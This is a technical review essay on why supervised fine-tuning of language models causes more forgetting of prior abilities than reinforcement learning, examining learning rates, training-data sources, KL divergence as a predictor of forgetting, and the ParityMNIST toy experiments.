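Some of these SFT losses are probably too large to be losses of knowledge. Chen and colleagues also ran their models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers over GPT-4's on ordinary requests. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of the time before training, 0.0% after SFT on the arithmetic puzzles, and 42.0% after RL on the same puzzles. It is more likely that the model had started to answer everything in the style of a puzzle solution after SFT than that ten thousand arithmetic puzzles had erased everything it knew about everyday subjects.

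The results of Huan and colleagues raise a similar doubt. Their SFT models fell from 35.7% to between 2% and 4% on HaluEval, one of their four low-reasoning benchmarks, which tests for made-up information. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports SFT runs from the same starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in which the HaluEval score rose, in one case from 54.7% to 76.0%. The two papers' scores for the starting model differ by 19 points, so they must be testing or scoring it differently, and a score of 2% may mostly reflect answers that the scoring program could not read.

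The MMLU-Pro scores in Lai and colleagues' experiments allow a rough split between the two kinds of loss. SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6% with a prompt that asks for reasoning first, and from 40.0% to 30.1% with a prompt that asks for the answer directly. Reasoning first therefore raised the starting model's score by 7.5 points but the SFT model's by only 0.5, as we would expect if SFT on the datasets' reference answers had taught the model to skip the reasoning or do it badly. That would explain about 7 of the 17 points lost with the reasoning prompt. The other 10 were also lost with the direct-answer prompt.

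Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, to look for changes that answer format could not explain. Their score is close to 1 when the same paragraphs remain similar to each other in the model's representations. For models with similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. SFT therefore changed much more than answer format, although a changed representation does not prove that the model lost knowledge.

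### The learning-rate objection

Too high a learning rate for SFT could cause a lot of avoidable forgetting, and a comparison with RL would then reflect the learning rate more than the training method. This objection applies most clearly to the comparison by Lai and colleagues, in which the main SFT runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the RL runs used 10⁻⁶. Some of the gap they found could come from that tenfold difference.

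It applies less well to Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. They tried five learning rates for SFT on language models, from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, and five for RL, from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the lowest SFT rate had given a better trade-off, those runs would have formed the frontier. The robot experiments used lower rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. SFT on the language tasks might still have done better at rates below 10⁻⁵.

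Chen and colleagues tested this objection and argue that lowering the learning rate only makes SFT trade accuracy on the new task for less forgetting. They used Self-SFT, which trains a model on its own correct responses, generated before training begins. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but accuracy on the new task was lower than at the higher rate. Training for ten passes through the data instead of two did not close this gap.

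The test behind this reply probably provides little evidence about larger models, because the higher learning rate of 10⁻⁴ is the default for their two smallest models, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Self-SFT also has a limited supply of good examples, since it can use only problems that the starting model already solves at least once in five attempts. Its failure to reach the target at a low rate therefore doesn't show that SFT on a stronger model's responses would fail too.

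The settings for the larger models are better evidence that an unusually high learning rate didn't cause the forgetting. The paper lists one learning rate for each model, and for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B it is 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the lowest rate that Shenfeld and colleagues tried on language models. At that rate, the Llama model still lost 38.5 points on other tasks after SFT on general knowledge.

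A lower learning rate doesn't always reduce forgetting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* compares rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ in short SFT runs. After one pass through the data, the IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower rate, where a second pass raised it only to 41.6%. The model also learned less at the lower rate. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 14.7% to 28.7% in one pass, compared with 44.3% at the higher rate. These runs started from a model without instruction training, and the slower ones may have stopped while it was still adopting a new style of response. Even so, the result is the opposite of what the objection predicts.

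The learning rate affects how much SFT forgets, and tuning it badly could exaggerate the gap with RL, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The missing experiment would train a model of at least 7 billion parameters on a stronger model's responses at several learning rates well below 5 × 10⁻⁶, continuing each run until it matched RL on the new task.

### Who wrote the training responses

Most of these comparisons change both the training method and the source of the responses. The RL models learn from their own responses, while the SFT models imitate another, usually stronger, model. Shenfeld and colleagues took their mathematics solutions from DeepSeek R1, sampling up to 16 responses per problem and keeping one that reached the right answer. Their chemistry answers came from GPT-4o, and their robot demonstrations came from an earlier robot model, RT-1. SFT might cause more forgetting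 only because it trains a small model to write like a very different one.

Self-SFT tests this because the starting model writes the training responses. Chen and colleagues report the losses from Self-SFT on their two smallest models, again in percentage points.

| Model | Trained on | SFT loss | Self-SFT loss | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instruction following | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
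| Llama 3.2 1B | General knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arithmetic puzzles | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Instruction following | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | General knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Arithmetic puzzles | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

The average loss is 21.2 points for SFT, 17.2 for Self-SFT and about half a point for GRPO. In three of the six cases, Self-SFT forgot more than SFT on the larger model's responses. Training on another model's responses therefore makes forgetting worse in some cases, most obviously when Llama learned instruction following, but SFT can cause heavy forgetting even on the model's own responses. These results come from the models trained at a high learning rate, 10⁻⁴, so the Self-SFT losses might well be smaller at a lower rate.

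The text of the responses still matters. Huan and colleagues made two sets of SFT data from the same questions and the same teacher, with the teacher's long "thinking" mode on for one set and off for the other. The model trained on the thinking responses did better at math, averaging 49.8% against 32.3%, but lost more on the low-reasoning benchmarks, averaging 21.1% against 29.0%. Most of the low-reasoning difference came from a single benchmark about the timing of everyday events, on which the model trained on thinking responses scored 38.2% and the other scored 66.1%.

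The source of the responses can also reduce forgetting in SFT. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on responses collected during an RL run forgot only slightly more than RL itself. RL therefore forgets less than SFT as people usually run the two methods, but this doesn't show that the SFT loss function causes the difference.

### Vision-language models that forget under RL

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge the finding directly in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, arguing that earlier experiments used tasks that were too familiar. For example, several of the image datasets in Lai and colleagues' sequence had been public for years before the model they trained was released, so the model may already have seen similar material. Luo and colleagues instead chose five datasets released between May and October 2025, on which the starting model scored poorly and gave the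 correct answers low probability. The tasks are medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts.

They trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on the five tasks in order. The table compares average accuracy just after training on each task with average accuracy at the end of the sequence. The last column shows the change from the starting model on 11 general image benchmarks not used in training.

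| Model | Method | Just after each task (%) | At the end (%) | Fall (points) | General benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SFT | 57.5 | 35.3 | 22.2 | −15.1 |
| 2B | GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 | −6.2 |
| 4B | SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 | −14.6 |
| 4B | GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 | −6.4 |
| 8B | SFT | 62.6 | 42.6 | 20.0 | −8.8 |
| 8B | GRPO | 66.1 | 56.6 | 9.5 | −4.7 |

These results show that RL is not immune to forgetting. The falls are averaged over all five tasks, including the last one, which the model had no chance to forget, so the average fall on the first four is a quarter larger. But GRPO still forgot about half as much as SFT at every size, which supports the weaker claim that RL forgets less.

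Even the weaker claim holds only on average. On DocVQA, a test of reading scanned documents, the 8B model scored 68.2% before training, 66.1% after SFT and 43.3% after GRPO. Its score also fell far more under GRPO than under SFT on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs.

Neither the use of images nor training on several tasks in a row explains why RL forgot so much more here than in earlier work, because Lai and colleagues did both. The choice of model doesn't seem to explain it either. They also ran GRPO on an 8B model from the Qwen3-VL family, using three of their older tasks, and the average fall was only 0.2 points. The most plausible remaining cause is the novelty of the tasks. If a model can already do most of a task, RL mainly has to make its good responses more frequent, whereas an unfamiliar task may require larger changes. The comparison doesn't isolate novelty,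 though, because the two experiments also differ in the number of tasks and in the KL penalty, which Lai and colleagues used in their main runs.

Luo and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and concluded that it fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn, but their figures are more mixed. With the penalty, both models' scores fell by 6.5 points, compared with 10.9 for the 4B model and 11.6 for the 2B model without it. The 4B model learned almost as much with the penalty and finished 3.7 points higher, while the 2B model learned much less and finished 2 points lower. They also say Shenfeld and colleagues partly credit the KL penalty for RL's advantage, which can't be right, since Shenfeld and colleagues' runs had no penalty.

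Their explanation for the weak effect is that the penalty limits changes on prompts from the current task, while forgetting happens on prompts from earlier ones. They prove a limit on forgetting in terms of KL on those earlier prompts:

change in average score ≤ B · √(K/2)

B is the range of possible scores. K is the KL divergence from the model just after it learned the old task to the current model, measured over whole responses and averaged over the old task's prompts. If scores run from 0 to 1 and K is 0.02 nats, the average score can change by at most 0.1. Once K reaches 2 nats, which is only 0.004 nats per token for a 500-token response, the limit is 1 and rules nothing out. The theorem therefore guarantees little forgetting when the model has barely changed on its old tasks, but it gives little information about how much a model will forget after a larger change.

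Measuring K requires prompts from the old tasks, which a developer may no longer have. Continual policy optimisation, a method proposed by Luo and colleagues, does not need them. After each task, it marks the parameters that moved the most and penalises moving them further during later tasks. On the 4B model, accuracy averaged 69.7% just after each task and 67.3% at the end, a fall of 2.4 points. Applying the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave a final average of 56.2%, barely above the 55.9% of GSPO, a variant of GRPO without the penalty. Much of the forgetting in the ordinary RL runs could therefore have been avoided without giving up what the model learned on the new tasks.

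## Evidence that KL on the new task predicts forgetting

The limit on forgetting that Luo and colleagues prove requires KL on prompts from the old task. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that prompts from the new task are enough. They call the relationship an empirical forgetting law:

Forgetting(π) ≈ f( average of KL(π0 || π) over prompts from the new task )

The function f rises with forward KL and doesn't depend on which algorithm, training labels or settings produced π. If an RL run and an SFT run on the same task end with the same forward KL, the two models should show the same amount of forgetting.

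It is surprising that KL on the new task predicts forgetting, because KL on one set of prompts puts no mathematical limit on how much the model changes on others. A model could in principle answer mathematics problems in an entirely new way and every other prompt as before. KL on mathematics would then be large and forgetting zero. Lambert calls the relationship surprising for much the same reason. Luo and colleagues argue that limiting KL on the current task can protect an old task only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. If the relationship holds, it must come from the way training changes a network that uses the same weights for every task.

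The law also needs less old-task data than other approaches, though it still needs some. A developer can measure KL without old-task data and use it to rank runs by how much they have probably forgotten. Predicting how many points a run will lose requires knowing f, and a developer can learn f only by testing some runs on old tasks.

### The ParityMNIST experiment

Testing the law properly requires hundreds of runs, many trained until they stop improving, which would take too much compute with RL on language models. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a small version of the problem, ParityMNIST, from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The model receives an image of a digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct.

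The network is fully connected, with 785 inputs, hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and 10 outputs, for a total of about half a million weights. The inputs are the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image and a flag set to +1 for digits and −1 for images from FashionMNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing in ten categories. The ten outputs represent digits in one task and kinds of clothing in the other.

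Shenfeld and colleagues first trained the network on both tasks together, using 500 images from each. They labelled each digit image with one of the five digits of the same parity, chosen at random, which taught the network to spread its probability over all five. They then trained it further on ParityMNIST alone and measured forgetting as the drop in its FashionMNIST accuracy.

This design makes many answer distributions equally correct, just as many different solutions to a mathematics problem can reach the right answer. Any split of probability among the five even labels gives 100% accuracy on a picture of a 6, but some splits are much further from the starting model than others. The experiment compares five ways of training:

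- GRPO, with a reward for naming a digit of the right parity
- GRPO with a KL penalty, at a coefficient of 0.1
- SFT with every even digit labelled 0 and every odd digit labelled 1
- SFT with even digits labelled 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5
- SFT on "oracle" labels, drawn from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting model

A made-up starting model shows how much the choice of labels matters. Suppose that for a picture of a 6, the model gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02, so it is right 90% of the time. The first three policies in the table are all 99% accurate and give 0.002 to every label they avoid. The last policy is the third one after more training, which lowers the probability of every label it avoids to 0.0002. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities, and it can't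 exceed 1.

| Policy after training | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads over all five even labels | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Answers 0 or 4 | 2.30 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Answers 0 | 3.16 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Answers 0, after more training | 5.05 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

For each method, Shenfeld and colleagues tried 15 learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, two learning-rate schedules, and one or two passes through the data, for a total of 60 training runs. They report "approximately 500 runs per method" because they also count checkpoints saved partway through, about eight for each training run. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence than 500 separate runs would. Still, 60 runs per method is far more than anyone could easily do with language models.

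The toy experiment reproduced the gap between RL and SFT. As accuracy rose, forgetting increased much more slowly under RL than under SFT on the arbitrary labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL instead of accuracy, the RL and SFT results fell on a single curve. A quadratic in KL accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

### Forward KL against other predictors

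Many things change together when a network trains, so a good fit for KL is more informative if other measures of change fit worse. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several other measures by fitting a quadratic function of each one to the ParityMNIST results. They used digit images, the inputs for the new task, to measure every change in the output distribution.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
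| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |

L1 distance adds up the absolute changes, while L2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. The spectral norm measures the most that a change in a layer's weights can stretch any input. Changes in weights predicted forgetting poorly, since some runs moved the weights a long way without forgetting and others forgot after small movements. Activations, the values inside the network's hidden layers, drifted during training, but the relation between drift and forgetting differed between training objectives, so no single curve could fit all the methods.

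These results count against the assumption behind many older remedies for forgetting, which try to keep the weights or internal features close to their old values. They also suggest that the law doesn't merely reflect more training doing more damage. If it did, the size of the weight change should have predicted forgetting much better.

Forward KL predicts forgetting only slightly better than reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues write that none of the alternatives "approached the predictive power of forward KL", but reverse KL left 7% of the variance unexplained and forward KL left 4%, each with a reported uncertainty of 1 percentage point. The fits don't show whether the difference would hold on other tasks. Reverse KL is also easier to measure in RL.

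The made-up example suggests one reason for forward KL's slight lead. Once a policy nearly always answers 0, more training can hardly change its reverse KL or total variation, but it can keep lowering the probabilities of the other labels, which raises forward KL. In that example, forward KL rose from 3.16 to 5.05 while reverse KL rose by only 0.09. If the same training keeps damaging performance on clothing, forward KL will continue to rise with the damage after the other two measures have nearly stopped changing. The ranking of the measures could therefore depend on how many runs continued well after reaching high accuracy.

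The table doesn't include KL on the old task, which would have been easy to measure in the toy setting and is the most natural benchmark for the law. Without it, we can't tell whether new-task KL loses information compared with the old-task KL it replaces. The nearest substitute is the Fisher-weighted weight change, which counts a change in a weight more heavily if the model's outputs on old-task inputs are sensitive to that weight. Measures of this kind approximate old-task KL when the changes are very small. The Fisher-weighted measure's R² of 0.58 probably reflects how poor the approximation becomes for large changes, so it isn't good evidence that old-task KL would predict badly.

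### Sparse updates and bfloat16 rounding

Another possible explanation for RL's mild forgetting is that RL leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models before and after RL and found that at least 68.5% of the weights hadn't changed. It attributed this mainly to training on responses close to what the model already produces. Because unchanged weights keep what they store, such sparse updates could protect old abilities regardless of KL.

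Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity came from the number format. Developers usually train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory by storing numbers less precisely. The gap between storable values grows with the size of the number, so a weight w has to change by roughly |w|/256 before its stored value changes. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical update would be about 26 times too small, and rounding would erase it.

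When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in float32, a more precise format, the models performed identically but the sparsity disappeared. They give no figures for this comparison. If "performed identically" covers the old benchmarks as well as the new task, sparsity can't explain why RL preserves old abilities. They also checked whether RL confines its changes to a few directions in the weights, and found that the updates had full rank under every algorithm.

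Later measurements agree that bfloat16 rounding hides small weight updates. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Most training systems also keep a float32 copy of the weights, in which small updates add up until the rounded value changes. A weight can therefore change slowly in float32 while its bfloat16 value stays the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes RL updates as nearly dense in float32 and sparse in bfloat16, but it attributes the sparsity to rounding, small steps, and a tendency of RL to avoid the directions that matter most in the pretrained weights.

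In bfloat16, RL leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted the unchanged weights because the original count had ignored any change of up to 0.00001, which would hide even the doubling of a very small weight. The recount found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. But this difference partly reflects the learning rate and therefore the size of the updates. Miahi and Belilovsky identify the learning rate as the main control on sparsity and note that RL usually needs a lower one than SFT to remain stable.

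### Changing the labels instead of the algorithm

If the law is right, how much a model forgets should depend on the distribution it ends up with, regardless of how it was trained. ParityMNIST allows a direct test because SFT can use any set of correct labels while everything else stays the same.

In the toy experiment, the two arbitrary labellings gave different trade-offs between digit accuracy and forgetting, but models trained on either one forgot about equally at the same KL. This is stronger evidence than the overlap between RL and SFT, because the two sets of SFT models learned to answer with different labels.

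SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than RL and gave the best trade-off. The oracle distribution is presumably the starting model's probabilities rescaled over the correct labels, which would give each even label a probability of 0.2 in the made-up example above. Ordinary SFT labels train the network to drop three or four of its five correct answers, while oracle labels only train it to stop giving wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient RL converges to the closest perfectly accurate policy under idealised conditions, so the fact that RL forgot more than oracle SFT suggests that real RL runs don't fully reach that policy, even in the toy experiment.

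The oracle result shows that SFT need not forget more than RL, but it was an unusually easy case. Pretraining had used random labels of the right parity, and the oracle labels must have looked very similar, so oracle SFT was close to resuming pretraining on the digit half of the data. The result also doesn't show whether forward KL predicts forgetting better than reverse KL or total variation does. Among all perfectly accurate distributions, the rescaled one also has the smallest reverse KL from the starting model, and none has a smaller total variation, so any of the three measures would have predicted that oracle labels cause the least forgetting.

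The oracle experiment exists only in the toy setting, where the network has ten possible answers and their probabilities are easy to read off. A language model has too many possible correct responses to a mathematics problem to list, but sampling from the model and discarding the wrong answers still draws from the same rescaled distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all perfectly accurate distributions, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the model. Chen and colleagues did nearly the same thing in Self-SFT, which trains on the starting model's own correct responses.

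Models trained with Self-SFT forgot far more than those trained with GRPO, and they had moved a long way from the starting model. After Llama 3.2 1B learned instruction following, its forward KL was 52.4 nats with Self-SFT and 2.6 with GRPO. The Self-SFT labels came from the right distribution, but the trained model didn't stay near it, perhaps because it learned the particular wording of a few samples from an enormous range of possible responses. The high KL and heavy forgetting fit the law in this case, but choosing labels close to the starting model wasn't enough to make the oracle recipe from the toy experiment work in language models.

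The remaining test was distillation, training a fresh copy of the starting model by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained one. Across a range of settings, the best SFT students matched their RL teacher on both digits and clothing to within noise. So low forgetting doesn't require RL's loss function, with its rewards and negative examples, provided the training labels are the right ones. The closest counterpart in language models is Chen and colleagues' finding that SFT on an RL run's responses led to little forgetting.

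These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, because Shenfeld and colleagues deliberately changed the labels and forgetting changed as the law predicts. But changing the labels didn't change KL alone. Labels further from the starting model also require different internal features and different changes to the output layer, and either could cause the forgetting. For example, SFT with every digit labelled 0 or 1 strengthens two outputs and weakens the other eight. FashionMNIST uses the same two outputs for T-shirts and trousers, so the network might start to label shoes and coats as T-shirts or trousers. The flag could prevent this, but training on digits doesn't reward the network for using it that way. KL on digits would then predict forgetting because it reflects how lopsided the shared outputs have become.

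Shenfeld and colleagues also examined individual training steps. They calculated which direction in the weights would most increase the loss on FashionMNIST, then compared it with the direction of each update. Steps that caused a larger change in KL on digits tended to point more in the direction of forgetting. The comparison ignores the length of the update, so step size alone doesn't explain the result. They conclude that high-KL updates drive forgetting, although a third factor could affect both a step's direction and its KL.

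### The fit in language models

The same kind of quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71 for language models, compared with 0.96 for the half-million-weight digit classifier. Accounts of the work don't always distinguish the two results. Lambert gives 0.96 as the strength of the relationship "across several training flavors of RL and SFT" and recommends KL as a way to estimate forgetting, without mentioning the classifier in that passage. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) correctly attributes the original finding to a simple network on a task like MNIST.

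Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, and point out that the residuals (the gaps between the fitted curve and the data) average zero. There is certainly some extra noise, since they could calculate KL exactly over ten labels but had to approximate it over whole responses. But the zero average doesn't support their explanation, because any least-squares fit with a constant term has residuals that average zero, whether the leftover variation is noise or the effect of something missing from the law. Repeating the measurements on the same models would show how much of the remaining 29% of the variation is noise.

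The lower R² doesn't necessarily mean larger prediction errors, because R² also depends on how much forgetting varies across runs. If predictions typically miss by 4 points, R² is 0.96 when forgetting has a standard deviation of 20 points across runs, but 0.71 when the standard deviation is 7.4 points. The highest learning rate in the toy experiment was more than 300 times the lowest, which probably produced models ranging from almost unchanged to badly damaged. A developer choosing between two similar runs needs the typical error in points, which neither R² gives.

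Differences between the methods could also inflate the fit. RL runs on language models generally had low KL and little forgetting, while SFT runs had more of both. A curve fitted to both groups can have a high R² even if KL is a poor predictor of which of two SFT runs forgot more. The two arbitrary labellings in the toy experiment partly address this worry. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues don't report separate fits for RL and SFT. Chen and colleagues found that a larger KL didn't reliably mean more forgetting when they compared only their two kinds of SFT.

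Both R² values also come from the same runs used to fit the curves. A quadratic has only three coefficients, so with hundreds of points in the toy experiment it is unlikely to have fitted much noise. The larger uncertainty is whether a curve fitted in one setting works in another. KL depends on the prompts and the length of the responses, and forgetting depends on the choice of benchmarks, so there is little reason to expect the same f for chemistry questions and tool use. A quadratic is also unreliable beyond the range of the data, because if it bends downwards, it eventually predicts that moving further from the starting model will restore lost abilities.

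Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only toy models and moderately sized language models, and that how the law behaves in the largest models is unknown. Their ICLR 2026 abstract still states that the shift measured by KL determines the degree of forgetting. They have good evidence for something close to this in the toy setting, ParityMNIST, where they ran all the experiments that changed the labels while keeping the rest of the training fixed. In language models, they have a fairly strong correlation.

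*Denser ≠ Better* (2026), by other researchers, uses the law to argue that a model trained to imitate a poorly matched teacher forgets more than it needs to. It first calculates how much extra forward KL the mismatch causes. It then explicitly assumes that the law holds for policies with equal success on the new task, and uses it to convert that KL into forgetting. The first step is a proof about distributions, but the conclusion about forgetting is only as reliable as the law.

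## Why on-policy training stays close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL matched the accuracy of SFT with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. The RL runs had no KL penalty, and the reward for a correct answer did not depend on how often the model had given it before. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small KL to on-policy data. RL can only reward responses that the model produces, so it mostly makes existing responses more common. SFT can pull the model towards text it would hardly ever have written.

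### Keeping only the correct answers

The four-answer example shows how this works. The starting model gives the correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and it is wrong the other half of the time. If we sample many answers and discard the wrong ones, 80% of what remains is A and 20% is B. A policy with those probabilities is always right, and its reverse KL is

0.8 · log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.1) = log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

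Now suppose a developer runs SFT on the answers of a teacher that always says B. The trained model can become just as accurate, but a policy that always answers B has a reverse KL of log(1/0.1), or about 2.30 nats. If the teacher always says A, the reverse KL is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92 nats. The policy SFT produces depends on the labels, which need not match the answers the starting model favored.

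Shenfeld and colleagues prove a lemma that covers the general case. Of all the distributions that give only correct answers, the one produced by discarding the model's wrong answers has the smallest reverse KL from the model. The proof splits the reverse KL of any perfectly accurate policy q into two parts:

KL(q || π0) = KL(q || filtered π0) − log s

Here s is the starting model's success rate, and "filtered π0" is the distribution of its correct answers. The second part is the same for every q, and the first part is zero only when q is filtered π0. For the policy that always answers B, the first part is 1.61 and the second is 0.69.

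The formula also implies that a perfectly accurate policy has a reverse KL of at least −log s on each prompt, where s is the starting model's success rate. This minimum is 0.69 nats if the model starts with a 50% success rate, 2.3 at 10% and 6.9 at 0.1%. So if the starting model almost never solves a task, even the closest perfectly accurate policy is far from it. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that RL caused much more forgetting when the starting model did badly on the new dataset.

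### From filtering to policy gradient

RL never filters the starting model's answers once and trains on the result. It takes many small steps, each on fresh samples. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the average policy-gradient update is

s · (average gradient of log π(y) over the current model's correct answers)

where s is now the current success rate. Apart from the factor s, this is the SFT update for a dataset of the current model's own correct answers. Each RL step is therefore a small SFT step towards a filtered version of the model as it is at that moment.

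Shenfeld and colleagues idealise this process as a loop:

1. Filter the current policy's answers to get a target, q. By the lemma, q is the perfectly accurate distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the current policy.
2. Refit the model to q by choosing, from all the policies the model can represent, the one with the smallest KL to the target, KL(q || π).

They then use standard results about such alternating procedures to argue that the loop converges to the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model among the perfectly accurate policies the model can represent. The result does not rely on a KL penalty.

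The theorem assumes a binary reward and a finite set of possible responses. The policies must form an exponential family, meaning their log-probabilities are linear in the adjustable parameters, apart from a term that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every policy must give every response nonzero probability, and the family must contain a perfectly accurate policy. Each refit must be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite total. Two of these conditions conflict if read literally, because a policy that gives every response nonzero probability can't be perfectly accurate. The theorem therefore has to describe a limit that training approaches.

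Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't in general form an exponential family, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a real language model. They offer the theorem as an explanation of the bias they observed.

The condition on refitting matters even in the four-answer example. If each answer has its own adjustable score and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, the policies do form an exponential family. One policy-gradient step changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. This product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for B, so A's probability grows relative to B's. If training follows the exact gradient until accuracy reaches 99%, A makes up about 98.5% of the correct answers, up from 80%. The reverse KL is then 0.80 nats, compared with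 0.64 for a policy of the same accuracy that keeps A and B in their original proportions. With further training, A's share approaches 100% and the reverse KL approaches 0.92.

Ordinary policy gradient misses the KL-minimal policy in this case because it takes a single small step, whereas the theorem assumes a full refit. It favours whichever correct answer the model already gave most often. The result is still far closer to the starting model than SFT on B would be, so on-policy training still tends to stay close to the starting model. The same effect may be one reason GRPO forgot more than SFT on oracle labels in the ParityMNIST experiment.

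The theorem also seems to allow small errors that would make its conclusion false. For example, the first refit might produce (0.7, 0.3) instead of (0.8, 0.2), an error of only 0.026 nats. No wrong answers would remain to discard, so every later round would leave the policy unchanged, and it would never reach the KL-minimal policy.

A further gap is that the theorem concerns reverse KL, while the best predictor of forgetting in ParityMNIST was forward KL. Forward KL can't rank perfectly accurate policies, because it is infinite for all of them. Below 100% accuracy the mismatch matters less, because at any fixed accuracy the policy that keeps the original proportions among the correct answers, and among the wrong ones, minimises both directions of KL. But forward KL depends heavily on when a run stops. If the four-answer model keeps those proportions while its accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%,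 reverse KL rises from 0.64 to 0.69 nats and forward KL from 1.61 to 2.76.

### Testing RL's ingredients separately

According to the projection argument, RL stays close to the starting model because it trains on on-policy data. But RL also differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers and often includes a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on their chemistry questions, using Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, to separate the effect of on-policy data from that of learning from wrong answers.

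| Objective | Who writes the responses | Uses wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes |
| SFT | Another model | No |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, which amounts to SFT on the model's current correct answers. SimPO learns from pairs of responses, and its loss falls as the correct response becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. For these pairs, Shenfeld and colleagues took the correct responses from their SFT data and sampled the wrong ones from an external model. They chose SimPO because simply raising the probability of correct responses and lowering that of wrong ones made training unstable.

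1–0 Reinforce gave much the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, also reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model than the other two. Learning from wrong answers made little difference within either pair.

This is roughly what the mathematics predicts for the on-policy pair. Subtracting the average reward from every reward turns wrong answers into negative examples but leaves the average gradient unchanged. Probabilities sum to 1, so making correct answers more likely already makes wrong ones less likely. Explicit negative examples mainly reduce the noise in the updates.

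The SimPO result is harder to interpret because its wrong answers came from another model. Lowering the probability of text that Qwen would rarely write may do little to correct Qwen's own mistakes. A fairer test would use wrong answers that the starting model wrote. Lambert concludes from this comparison that on-policy data fully account for the difference between the methods, but one task and one model of 3 billion parameters are limited evidence for that claim.

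Chen and colleagues tested the KL penalty by running GRPO with β = 0.05 and with β = 0. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar except when they trained the Llama models on instruction following. That fits the four-answer example, where the optimal policies under β = 0 and β = 0.05 are almost the same. Lai and colleagues also conclude from their own experiments that the penalty isn't the main reason RL causes less forgetting.

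Chen and colleagues then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is essentially 1–0 Reinforce. The result was clearest for Qwen 2.5 7B trained on arithmetic puzzles. It gained 11.9 points with REINFORCE, slightly more than with SFT, and lost nothing on other tasks, where SFT had caused large losses. Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.6 points on general knowledge with REINFORCE, again with no loss on other tasks.

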